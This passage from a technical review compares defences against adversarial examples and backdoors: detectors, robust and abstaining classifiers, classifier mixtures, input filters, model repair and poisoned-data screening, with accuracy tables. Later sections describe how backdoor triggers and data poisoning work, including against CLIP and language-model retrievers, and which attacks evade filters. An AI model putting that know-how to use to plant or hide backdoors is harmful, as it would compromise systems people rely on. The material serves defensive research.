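By the time Tramèr published the test, researchers had broken several of the surveyed detectors with stronger, adaptive attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detection methods in one paper in 2017. Because of that result, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, compared their own method only with detectors whose designers had tested them against attackers who knew about the detector. Robust classifiers have a poor record too. According to Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence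 in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against small changes to inputs, and only a handful have worked as well as claimed. The other defences usually seemed robust because they were tested with weak attacks, which missed manipulations that do exist.

The test also applies to RADAR, the adversarially trained detector reported to lose no clean accuracy. Its smallest CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean error of 7.6%. The detector wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs and misses about 1% of attacks on average, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is about 86%. If that held against every attack at a budget of 16/255, it would imply a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the record is 73.71%. The same result at a budget of 8/255 would be less surprising, because it would imply 86% at 4/255, where Tramèr's best classifier from 2021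 already had 79% and newer ones are probably better.

Lapid and colleagues tested RADAR against adaptive attacks, which sets it apart from most of the surveyed detectors. But they designed the attacks themselves, and they had trained RADAR on attacks that also aimed to fool both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr found that some earlier teams had also tried adaptive attacks but probably hadn't made them strong enough. A determined attempt by an outside team to break RADAR would provide much better evidence.

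### How far the argument reaches

The classifier in Tramèr's proof requires too much computation for anyone to run. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can be changed to up to nine settings, counting its original one, so an exhaustive search would cover up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. A detector might therefore do something useful that no practical classifier can. The theorem is a reason to doubt a detector's results only if unlimited computing would not make robust classification much easier.

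Tramèr gives two reasons to think that computing power isn't what limits robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the training data required holds regardless of computing power, and adversarial training can already fit its training images almost perfectly. Neither reason is conclusive. Theorists have constructed artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible but takes an impractical amount of computation, and Tramèr leaves the general question open.

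The factor of two also leaves room for progress. Tramèr's figure of 79% for a classifier at 4/255 is well above the 66% that the best 2021 model in the earlier table of synthetic-data results reached at 8/255. A detector with 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have been a clear improvement in 2021, and it would have implied only a classifier with 75% at 4/255, which is plausible.

The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small area of a picture by any amount. A patch's size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A patch in the top left corner followed by another in the bottom right doesn't add up to one patch of twice the size, so the step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails. The test also can't be used on detectors whose designers report only ROC-AUC.

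### Certified detectors

Certified defences can be compared more reliably, because their figures don't depend on the strength of an attack. Tramèr compared CROWN-IBP, a certified classifier from 2020, with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the detector has 37% certified robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, and the classifier has 39% certified accuracy at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the detector has 32% at 16/255 and the classifier has 33% at 8/255. The detector therefore covers about twice the budget with almost the same accuracy, as the theorems would suggest. When both have a budget of 8/255, the detector is about 4 points more accurate.

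The close match could be partly luck. Tramèr points out that extra computing helps with certification, since one could in principle certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. A slow certified classifier could therefore be much better than the practical one in this comparison. Certified classifiers have also improved. SortNet, which never refuses an input, has 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, higher than the 2021 detector's.

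This kind of certified detector has an extra "abstain" class, and the proof shows that the network puts every allowed version of a picture in either the correct class or the abstain class. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use several abstain classes so that different kinds of attacked picture can go to different ones. Adding classes alone doesn't work well because training tends to leave some unused, so they add a loss term that encourages the network to use them all. They report better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

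These detectors train the network to classify and to reject inputs at the same time, so they aren't screening defences. They can therefore lose clean accuracy by either mislabelling or rejecting ordinary pictures.

### A wider refusal region

A trade-off remains even if the classifier is fixed and only the set of inputs it refuses changes. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove this for two classes in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. They count a clean input as an error if the system mislabels or refuses it, but an attacked input only if the system mislabels it. When the system starts refusing inputs in an additional region, clean inputs there that it used to label correctly become errors, while attacked inputs there that it used to mislabel no longer count as errors. Clean error therefore rises and error under attack falls, whichever region is added.

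In one of their examples, each input is a positive number drawn from an exponential distribution, with rate 1.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other. The best boundary is at about 1.1, where clean error is 31%. The attacker changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the classes more alike and raises the error to 40%. If the system refuses every input between 0.8 and 1.4, the error under attack falls to 31%, but the clean error rises to 40%. Here the system loses about one point of clean accuracy for each point it gains under attack.

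Al Makdah and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST with four networks that gave no classification when their confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1, clean error increased and error under attack decreased for all four.

In the proof, clean error rises only if some correctly labelled ordinary inputs fall in the new region. If there are empty gaps between the classes, as Yang and colleagues believe, a detector can refuse everything in those gaps without raising false alarms. Al Makdah and colleagues assume in their proof that there are no such gaps. Real detectors do raise false alarms, either because the gaps aren't completely empty or because the detectors can't locate them precisely.

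Widening the refusal region lowers accuracy by leaving some ordinary inputs without a label, whereas adversarial training lowers it by moving the classifier's boundaries so that some ordinary inputs get a wrong label. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open which approach gives the better trade-off overall, and whether adjusting the boundaries and the refusal region together would improve on both.

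## Can screening and a robust model be combined without losing accuracy?

Combining the two kinds of defence recovers some clean accuracy, but so far it has also reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best mixtures of an accurate and a robust classifier label about 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, 1.5 points more than the best single robust model, but they are at least 4 points less accurate under attack. Robust classifiers that can also refuse inputs usually gain protection but lose clean accuracy. Sending only suspicious inputs to a robust model should, in theory, lose the least clean accuracy, because a false alarm then leads to a slightly less reliable answer instead of no answer.

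### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run two classifiers on every picture and take a weighted average of their class probabilities:

mixed probability of class *i* = (1 − α) · *g*ᵢ(*x*) + α · *h*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *g* is an ordinary classifier, *h* is a robust one, and α is the weight on the robust one. Suppose an attacker makes the ordinary classifier completely certain of a wrong class. That class gains 1 − α, so the robust classifier is sure to overrule it only if its own lead for the right class over the runner-up is at least

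(1 − α) / α

To avoid being outvoted, the robust classifier would need a lead of 25 percentage points at α = 0.8 and 100 points at α = 0.5. Below 0.5, it could always be outvoted.

With α = 0.8, the mixture gives the robust classifier's probabilities a weight of 0.8 and the ordinary classifier's a weight of 0.2. If the ordinary classifier gives an unaltered picture of a cat a probability of 1 for "cat", while the robust one gives 0.40 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", the mixture gives "cat" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 and "dog" 0.36. This corrects the robust classifier's mistake. If an attack then makes the ordinary classifier give "dog" a probability of 1, the result depends on the robust classifier's margin. When the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the mixture is still correct, with 0.56 for "cat" and 0.36 for "dog". But when it gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.35, the mixture gives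 "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.48. Mixing therefore loses robust accuracy on pictures like this one, which the robust classifier alone would have classified correctly.

The method works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the right answers are on attacked pictures and the wrong ones are on unattacked pictures. Ordinary classifiers, by contrast, are often more confident in a wrong answer under attack than in a right answer without one.

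Adaptive smoothing chooses the mixing weight α separately for each picture. Bai and colleagues adapted one of the early detectors, a small network attached to a classifier, to set this weight instead of raising an alarm. For suspicious pictures, it gives the robust classifier more weight. The mixing network is robust mainly to the types of attack used in its training, so the researchers trained it on attacks that take the whole system into account.

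Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, keep α fixed and change the two classifiers' outputs before mixing them. They turn the ordinary classifier's output into a plain vote, with 100% for its chosen class, which removes its misleading confidence. They then apply a three-parameter formula to the robust classifier's scores *z*, after rescaling them to have mean 0 and variance 1:

new score = *s* · |clamp(*z* + *c*)|^*p*, with its original sign restored

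The clamp pulls low scores towards zero, and *c* sets which scores count as low. The power *p* makes large scores larger relative to small ones, and *s* sets the overall scale. The formula almost never changes which class the robust classifier scores highest. It increases that class's lead when the lead is clear and reduces it when two classes have similar scores, so the robust classifier has less weight on the pictures where it is most likely to be wrong.

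To choose the parameters, Bai and colleagues attack the robust classifier once on a small set of pictures. For each of 512 settings of *s*, *p* and *c*, they find the lead that 98.5% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack exceed, which determines α. They keep the setting in which the fewest of its mistakes on ordinary pictures exceed that lead, because the ordinary classifier can't correct those. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The attack on 1,000 pictures takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one GPU.

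RobustBench lists both mixtures, and as of April 2026 it had no newer ones for CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 system | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single robust model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Probable robust half of MixedNUTS (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The identification in the second row is a fairly safe inference. Bai and colleagues report that mixing cut the robust classifier's errors on ordinary pictures by 28.53% and raised its errors under attack by 4.70%, and only these starting figures on the leaderboard fit both changes. MixedNUTS therefore has 1.9 points more clean accuracy than its robust classifier alone, and 1.4 points less robust accuracy. That loss is close to the one they specified, since 98.5% of 71.07% is 70.0%.

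Compared with the best single model, MixedNUTS gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.0 points of robust accuracy. By the average-accuracy formula, it does better than that model when fewer than about 27% of inputs are attacks. The best undefended model, which has 99.5% clean accuracy and presumably no robustness, does better than MixedNUTS when fewer than about 6% of inputs are attacks. A mixture that used the 2024 model as its robust half would probably be better than MixedNUTS. If the relative changes in error stayed the same, it would have about 95.5% clean and 72.5% robust accuracy.

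MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.19%, which is 4.3 points below the best undefended model but slightly above RobustBench's undefended network (94.78%). The best undefended model is the fairer comparison because the ordinary half of MixedNUTS is a state-of-the-art network trained on extra data.

Mixing helps most on CIFAR-100, where robust models lose the most clean accuracy. Compared with the best single robust model there, MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy by 7.86 points, to about 83.1%, and lowers robust accuracy by 0.87 points, to about 41.8%. The single model would have higher average accuracy only if more than about 90% of inputs were attacks. Adaptive smoothing has higher clean accuracy than MixedNUTS, at 85.21%, but lower robust accuracy, at 38.72%. The effect is smaller on ImageNet, where MixedNUTS makes about 12% fewer errors than the robust model on clean images and 2.6% more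 under attack.

Bai and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with attacks they adapted to their own defence, which is a better test than off-the-shelf attacks but a weaker one than attacks by outsiders. The way the mixture is built also gives some reason to trust the results. With a fixed α, the mixture is correct wherever the robust classifier is correct by a large enough margin, whatever the ordinary classifier outputs. If the robust classifier is certified to keep such a margin, the certificate also holds for the mixture.

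The extra computation needed to run two models depends on which one the operator already runs. Bai and colleagues report that adding the ordinary classifier to the robust one increases the computation per picture by as little as 24.8%, because the robust classifier is so large. By the same figures, an operator who now runs only the ordinary classifier would need about five times as much computation to run both. The operator also needs an adversarially trained model, although a published one will do.

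Bai and colleagues tested a possibly simpler alternative to the mixture, a single TRADES network of the same total size. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it did no better than the smaller TRADES network. They suspect that the training settings didn't suit the larger size, so this is weak evidence against a well-tuned large network.

### Robust classifiers that may abstain

Chow's rule adds refusal to a finished classifier, whereas *ATRO* trains both a classifier and a separate rejection function. Training minimises the same loss as in Chow's rule, but on the worst version of each input that the attacker can produce, so the system learns to refuse where it can't answer reliably under attack.

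The image test in *ATRO* has only two classes, "airplane" and everything else in CIFAR-10, with a refusal cost of 0.3. If one test picture in ten is an airplane, as in the full CIFAR-10 test set, always answering "not an airplane" would give an error of only 10%, with or without an attack. On ordinary pictures, the system's error was 4.0% and it refused 1.6%, so its end-to-end clean accuracy was at least 94.4%. Under attacks of up to 8/255, its error was 16.7%, which is about half that of a similar system without adversarial training but still above that 10%. By the lower limit Tramèr used for published detectors, its robust accuracy with detection was at least 78% against those attacks.

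A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines true confidence as the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. When confidence is above one half, true confidence is also above one half if the answer is right, because the two are equal, and below one half if the answer is wrong, because the other classes share the remaining probability. A system with access to both numbers could therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones on these inputs.

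A deployed system has no access to the correct class, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra part of the network to estimate true confidence. It outputs a factor between 0 and 1, which they multiply by the confidence. If the classifier gives "dog" 70% and the correct class, "cat", 20%, the factor should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. They prove that right and wrong answers remain separable if the factor's error is small enough for the given confidence. With an additive error of up to 0.05, for instance, confidence has to be above about 53% instead of 50%. In their experiments, only about half of attacked pictures meet the condition, and an operator can't tell which ones.

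In practice, estimated true confidence improves only slightly on ordinary confidence. Pang and colleagues set each rejector to refuse at most 5% of correctly classified pictures and measured accuracy on the pictures it accepted, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Refusing at low ordinary confidence gave 86.52% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 57.30% on attacked ones, while using estimated true confidence gave 86.91% and 58.21%. In a separate test, the actual true confidence, which can't be computed without the correct labels, gave 96.55% and 88.75%, so most of the potential benefit has not been achieved. They also tested ATRO on all ten classes and got only 73.42% and 36.04%. The original ATRO paper gives no full method for more than two classes, so these low scores may partly reflect how Pang and colleagues extended it.

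Both methods treat any refusal under attack as acceptable, however small the change to the input. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the rejection loss that penalises refusing slightly altered inputs, designed consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) with that penalty in mind. CPR takes a trained robust classifier and uses ten steps of PGD to search a small neighbourhood of each input for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it refuses the input. On CIFAR-10 the neighbourhood extends about 1.4 colour steps in each direction.

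This resembles Tramèr's construction of a detector from a robust classifier, which would search up to 4 steps away for a budget of 8. The smaller radius greatly reduces false alarms but gives less protection. For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for a system that refuses inputs within a distance δε of the boundary. Its error is at most the original classifier's robust error at a budget of (1 − δ)ε, even if refusing an input changed by up to (1 − 2δ)ε counts as an error. With a radius of 1.4 and a budget of 8, the classifier only has to be robust to changes of 6.6 steps, and the bound holds even if refusing changes of up to about 5.2 steps counts as an error.

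Chen and colleagues tested several abstaining classifiers against attacks adapted to each. The end-to-end figures below are calculated from each classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepted and its refusal rate.

| CIFAR-10 system | Accepted accuracy | Ordinary inputs refused | End-to-end clean accuracy | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, never refuses | 84.84% | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
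| Adversarial training, refuses at low confidence | 90.55% | 13.00% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| Coupled rejection metrics | 89.36% | 12.09% | 78.6% | 48.8% |
| Extra "refuse" class | 88.13% | 2.07% | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| CPR on adversarial training | 89.05% | 9.57% | 80.5% | 56.7% |
| CPR on TRADES | 86.30% | 9.57% | 78.0% | 57.1% |

All but one of these systems have lower end-to-end clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, although all are more accurate on the pictures they accept. The exception adds a "refuse" class but rarely refuses anything. Its higher accuracy probably comes more from its training, which gives extra weight to clean pictures, than from its refusals.

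Compared with plain adversarial training, CPR lowers end-to-end clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy with detection by 9.1, so its average accuracy is higher only when more than about 32% of inputs are attacks. That calculation counts each refusal of an ordinary picture as a full error, but the classifier would have misclassified more than half of the pictures CPR refused. If a refusal is less than about 55% as bad as an error, CPR is also better on ordinary pictures.

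Penalising refusals of slightly altered pictures hardly affects CPR. On CIFAR-10, its total loss under attack, where 1 is the worst possible, is 0.433 when only refusals of clean pictures count as errors, and stays at 0.433 when refusals of pictures altered by up to a tenth of the budget also count. With the same change in counting, the loss for CCAT, the detector-like defence that refuses after tiny changes, rises from 0.723 to 1.000.

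The robust accuracy figures come from only 1,000 pictures and are uncertain by about 3 points, so CPR's gain is clear but the smaller differences are not. The figures also depend on the attack used. CCAT's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 43.7% under the attack from its original paper and 27.7% under a stronger one. CPR has so far been tested mainly against its designers' own attacks. CPR is also slower, since each picture needs ten extra forward and backward passes.

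### A filter or detector in front of a robust model

Xu and colleagues tried the simplest combination on MNIST, placing a filter before an adversarially trained network. They let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the attacked digits was 87.60% with the filter alone, 14.84% with adversarial training alone and 94.21% with both.

Adversarial training probably did so badly because the network had trained only against changes smaller than 0.4. Chen and colleagues saw an even sharper collapse in a network trained for a budget of 0.3, whose robust accuracy fell from 84.7% at 0.3 to zero at 0.4. A filter that removes most of the change could leave one small enough for the network to handle, which would explain why the two together did better than either alone.

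However, the attacks were not designed to account for the filter, so 94.21% is not a robust accuracy. Filtering also suits MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits much better than colour photographs.

The filter lowers clean accuracy further, beyond what the robust model has already lost. If filtering reduced the 2024 record-holder's clean accuracy by as much as it reduced that of Xu and colleagues' undefended network, 5-bit colour rounding would lower it from 93.68% to about 93.4%, and the 2×2 median filter would lower it to about 88.1%. A robust model may lose less, since it has been trained to ignore small changes, but that would have to be measured. A detector that rejects inputs also adds to the loss. With a 4.93% false-alarm rate, independent of the model's errors, the record-holder's end-to-end accuracy would be 89.1%.

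### Sending only flagged inputs to the robust model

An operator can avoid most of this double cost by keeping the accurate model for ordinary use and running the robust one only when a detector raises an alarm. Let *a* be the accurate model's clean accuracy and *f* the false-alarm rate. Among the ordinary inputs that the detector flags, let *a*_F be the share that the accurate model would have got right and *m*_F the share that the robust model gets right. Then

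end-to-end clean accuracy = *a* − *f* · (*a*_F − *m*_F)

If alarms are independent of both models' errors, *a*_F and *m*_F are just the two models' overall clean accuracies, *a* and *m*, and the formula becomes

end-to-end clean accuracy = (1 − *f*) · *a* + *f* · *m*

Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy *a* of 94.84%, and their detector has a false-alarm rate *f* of 4.93%. Refusing every flagged picture lowers accuracy to 90.2%. Passing flagged pictures to the 2024 record-holder instead gives 0.9507 × 94.84% + 0.0493 × 93.68%, or about 94.8%, so the false alarms lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even with the 2018 robust model, which has 87.14% clean accuracy, the result is about 94.5%.

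If false alarms are independent of the models' errors, there is no longer a break-even false-alarm rate. The system is at least as accurate on ordinary inputs as the robust model, however often the detector is wrong, as long as the accurate model is more accurate than the robust one. With the 2024 model as backup, the detector could flag half of all ordinary pictures and clean accuracy would still be about 94.3%. An operator can therefore set a much stricter threshold than if every alarm meant a refusal. But independence may fail. In the worst case, every false alarm falls on a picture that only the accurate model gets right, and accuracy is 89.9%, no better than with refusals.

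The disadvantage appears under attack. A detector that refuses has succeeded once it flags an attacked picture, but here the robust model still has to label that picture correctly. Let *u* be the share of inputs for which some allowed version, possibly the unaltered one, passes the detector and gets a wrong answer from the accurate model. Let *r* be the robust model's robust accuracy. The two systems then have at least these accuracies under attack:

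refusing flagged inputs: 1 − *f* − *u*

passing them to the robust model: *r* − *u*

If an attacker can get past the detector on only 6% of pictures (*u* = 6%), which would take an excellent detector, the minimum accuracy is about 89% with refusals and 68% with the record-holding robust model as backup. This gap of about 21 points is the same for any *u*. If accuracy under attack equals these minimums, passing flagged inputs to the robust model gives higher average accuracy than refusing them when fewer than about 18% of all inputs are attacks. But if *u* is 40%, the minimum with the backup drops to 34%, less than half of what the robust model achieves alone.

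This arrangement takes less computation than a mixture, because the robust model runs on only about 5% of ordinary pictures at this false-alarm rate. The detector's own computation offsets part of the saving. Feature squeezing, for example, runs the accurate classifier on four versions of every picture.

Adaptive smoothing gives some idea of how this would work in practice, since its mixing network blends the two models where a detector would switch between them. Its ordinary model probably has a clean accuracy of 98% or more, and its robust model about 93%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula would predict a clean accuracy of almost 98%, but the measured figure is 95.23%. A switching system would score that low only if it sent more than half of ordinary pictures to the robust model. The comparison is rough, because a mixture can also lose accuracy in other ways. Still, it suggests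 that a detector facing attackers who know about it has to flag far more ordinary pictures than the false-alarm rates in most detector papers imply.

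## Does the comparison hold for other tasks and other attacks?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers facing small changes to their inputs. For other tasks and attacks, neither kind of defence consistently preserves clean accuracy better. In the most comprehensive test on hidden triggers, filtering lowered clean accuracy slightly more than repairing the model did on most datasets. Removing suspicious training data has mostly lowered clean accuracy less than robust training has. Few studies test both kinds of defence on the same task, and some of those measure protection but not the loss of clean accuracy.

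### Particle physics

Particle physicists train networks on simulated collisions to pick out rare events, such as those that produce a Higgs boson. They worry that the simulation differs from reality in some way the usual checks miss, not that someone will attack the network. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) built CONSERVAttack to estimate how much harm such a difference could do. It alters simulated events to mislead the network while keeping the distribution of each measured quantity and the linear correlations between quantities almost the same. Their main measure is the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted class changes.

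With full access to an undefended Higgs network, the attack reached a fooling ratio of about 0.89. To test defences, Bechtle and colleagues mostly used events altered to mislead other networks that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. These events gave a ratio of about 0.70 without a defence. Adversarial training lowered the ratio to about 0.20 on average, or 0.15 using the best training round in each run. A separate detector network lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, where an altered event counts as fooling the system only if it changes the label and passes the detector.

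These attacks weren't adaptive, which is reasonable for the purpose because simulation errors don't adapt to a defence. But the detector was trained on the same kind of altered event, so its low fooling ratio doesn't show how well it would detect a different kind of error.

The detector gives better protection against this attack, but these results don't show which defence does less harm to performance on clean events. Bechtle and colleagues measured the detector's clean efficiency, the share of unaltered events it accepts, on a different task: telling the particle jets of top quarks from those of W bosons. At strict thresholds it accepted about 80%, a false-alarm rate of about 20%. They give no matching figure for adversarial training, but they warn that it can make a network worse on clean events when training data are plentiful. When they cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events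 to 5,000, adding altered events slightly improved performance on clean ones.

Rejecting an event in physics loses data but doesn't produce a wrong answer. Losing a fifth of events at random raises the statistical uncertainty of a simple count by about 12%. The losses weren't entirely random, though. Bechtle and colleagues trained ten detectors and found that two, three or four of them flagged the same clean event more often than chance would predict. Retraining the detector wouldn't remove those false alarms, and they could bias a measurement if they occurred at different rates in real and simulated data. But the detectors accepted real collisions at almost the same rate as simulated ones.

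### Filtering hidden triggers or repairing the model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model gives the answer the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and behaves normally otherwise. A defender can try to remove triggers from incoming pictures or remove the rule from the model.

*Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on the same backdoored classifiers. Its best filter, AIF, trains against a second network that generates triggers likely to mislead the classifier. Training the filter requires access to the classifier but doesn't change the classifier's weights. The repair method, NAD, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on clean pictures and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

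| Trigger (CIFAR-10) | Repair: clean accuracy lost | Repair: attacks that still work | Repair: accuracy lost on triggered pictures | Filter: clean accuracy lost | Filter: attacks that still work | Filter: accuracy lost on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 3.8 points | 35.7% | 41.7 points | 5.6 points | 2.4% | 9.0 points |
| Blended noise | 2.5 | 1.8% | 28.9 | 4.9 | 1.1% | 6.0 |
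| Blended pictures | 3.9 | 1.6% | 18.9 | 5.2 | 2.0% | 7.1 |
| Different for each input | 3.0 | 1.8% | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3% | 11.9 |
| Slight warping | 3.0 | 0.9% | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.2% | 5.7 |

The accuracy lost on triggered pictures is the classifier's original clean accuracy minus its accuracy on triggered pictures after the defence. It matters because a defence can stop the classifier from giving the attacker's chosen answer without making it give the right one.

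Repair loses less clean accuracy than the filter in every row, by 1.8 points on average. The filter does far better on triggered pictures in the first three rows, where the attacker reuses a small set of fixed triggers. Repair is at least as good on every measure in the last two rows, where the trigger's effect on the pixels depends on the picture. Averaged over all five attacks, the filter gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of pictures carry a trigger.

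The results also depend on the dataset. On GTSRB, a collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign, neither defence lowered average clean accuracy, and repair raised it slightly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both defences lowered it by less than a percentage point, but an average of 43% of attacks still worked after repair, compared with 1% after filtering.

Pruning, which removes the parts of the network that ordinary pictures activate least, did worse than either. Do and colleagues kept pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by 10%, and most of the attacks still worked. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) tested pruning against a more recent backdoor and found no amount of pruning that gave both high clean accuracy and low attack success.

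Do and colleagues also turned their filters into detectors, which reject a picture if filtering changes the classifier's label. They say this avoids the filter's loss of clean accuracy, because false alarms reduce only the number of pictures processed. Here they are again using accepted accuracy. If each rejection counts as an error, the detector can't be more accurate than the filter, because it is correct only when the filtered and unfiltered pictures both get the right label. For a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the filter loses 4.7 points and the detector rejects 8.6% of ordinary pictures, so the detector's end-to-end loss must be between 4.7 and 6.7 points.

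### Why a fixed trigger is easier to screen

Someone who attacks a filtered classifier with small perturbations can study the filter and search for a new perturbation for every picture. A backdoor attacker has to choose the trigger before training ends. If the defender adds the filter afterwards, the trigger works only when it happens to survive filtering. The attacker can't easily switch to another trigger, because the model has learned to respond only to the original.

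Detectors can also exploit the regularity of a fixed trigger. STRIP, a detector that Do and colleagues tested, blends each incoming picture with many others. An ordinary picture's label changes from blend to blend, but a strong fixed trigger keeps producing the same label. With a 10% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, STRIP missed almost none of the patch and noise triggers, but more than 90% of both the warping triggers and the input-specific triggers, which don't survive blending.

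This advantage largely disappears if the attacker plans for screening. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found that DataElixir, a diffusion filter, cut the average success rate of five older backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 1.3%. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested it against a newer, less visible backdoor on a version of the same dataset, and attack success fell only from 98.3% to 78.3%. The gap is very large, though the set-ups differ.

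SemPurify blurs each picture to break up any trigger, then rebuilds it with an image generator guided by a description of the original's content. Averaged over the five attacks, it lowers clean accuracy from 89.5% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 90.8% on GTSRB, and leaves attack success at 1.2% and 2.4%. The loss of clean accuracy from other filters varies widely. SampDetox, which adds noise and then removes it, lowers clean accuracy on GTSRB to 51.9%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point but leaves attack success at 29%. Yu and colleagues didn't compare any of these filters with repair.

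### A newer comparison on CLIP models

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. It mainly covers training data, but it also tests BDetCLIP, a detector for live inputs, and two methods that repair a backdoored CLIP model by fine-tuning it. The table compares each defence with an undefended model under the same attack.

| Backdoor | Detector (BDetCLIP): clean change | Detector: cut in attack success | Repair (CleanCLIP): clean change | Repair (CleanCLIP): cut in attack success | Repair (CleanerCLIP): clean change | Repair (CleanerCLIP): cut in attack success |
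|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | −5.4 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 37.5 |
| BadCLIP | −2.9 | 29.6 | −12.1 | 10.3 | −8.9 | 1.2 |
| BadCLIP++ | −2.4 | 83.3 | −1.4 | 4.0 | −15.6 | 2.4 |
| C² Attack | −5.2 | 0 | +3.5 | 91.8 | – | – |

The detector is clearly better against BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, and a repair method is clearly better against the other two attacks, so an operator who doesn't know which backdoor to expect has little reason to prefer either approach on protection alone. The detector's loss on ordinary inputs is more predictable, at 2.4 to 5.4 points, whereas repair ranges from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 15.6. The results for Patch Backdoor change in large steps across the defences, such as 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 points, which suggests that they are based on only a handful of test cases.

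Repair also fails in other settings. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested fine-tuning on clean data against a backdoor in a retriever, the part of a search system that picks which documents to read. On one set of questions, the trigger still lowered the score by about 29 to 30 points after fine-tuning, with or without pruning first. However, repair can leave scores on ordinary inputs almost intact. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuning method lowered no ordinary benchmark score by more than 0.12.

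### Screening the training data instead

TraceGuard screens training data rather than live inputs, removing suspicious image-text pairs before training. Users never see its false alarms, but each one removes a good training example, which may make the model less accurate. Its false-alarm rate therefore isn't comparable to that of a detector that screens live inputs.

A small number of poisoned examples can only affect a model if they all push it in the same direction. This tends to leave traces across the dataset, such as an unusual phrase attached to many unrelated pictures, or a picture whose nearest neighbours have captions very different from its own. TraceGuard ranks the examples by several such signs and removes a group that scores highly on more than one. Across 19 attacks, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

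Li and colleagues compared it with RoCLIP and RobustIT, two training methods meant to resist poisoning. RoCLIP applies to models that match pictures with text, and RobustIT applies to models that answer questions about pictures.

| Attack | Data filtering (TraceGuard): clean change | Data filtering: cut in attack measure | Robust training: clean change | Robust training: cut in attack measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
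| MM-Poison | −0.49 points | 19.81 | −58.99 (RoCLIP) | 20.76 |
| MP-Nav | −14.17 | 93.67 | −36.83 (RobustIT) | 94.33 |
| VL-Trojan | −1.19 | 96.08 | −92.40 (RobustIT) | 96.56 |
| Shadowcast | −18.83 | 97.00 | −13.67 (RobustIT) | 89.50 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | −1.19 | −0.92 | −17.80 (RoCLIP) | 92.92 |

On MM-Poison, the two defences give almost the same protection, but robust training lowers clean accuracy by 59 points, which ruins the model for ordinary use. Robust training surely does not normally cause so large a loss. Li and colleagues used each method's published settings where they could, and those settings may have suited this dataset badly. Simpler data filters did nearly as well as TraceGuard here, so the advantage seems to come from filtering in general.

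Across all the attacks on which Li and colleagues tested RoCLIP or RobustIT, TraceGuard left the model better at ordinary tasks than those defences did in 11 of 15 cases, worse in three and the same in one. One of the three was Shadowcast, where TraceGuard's filtering lost 5 points more than robust training but also stopped more of the attack.

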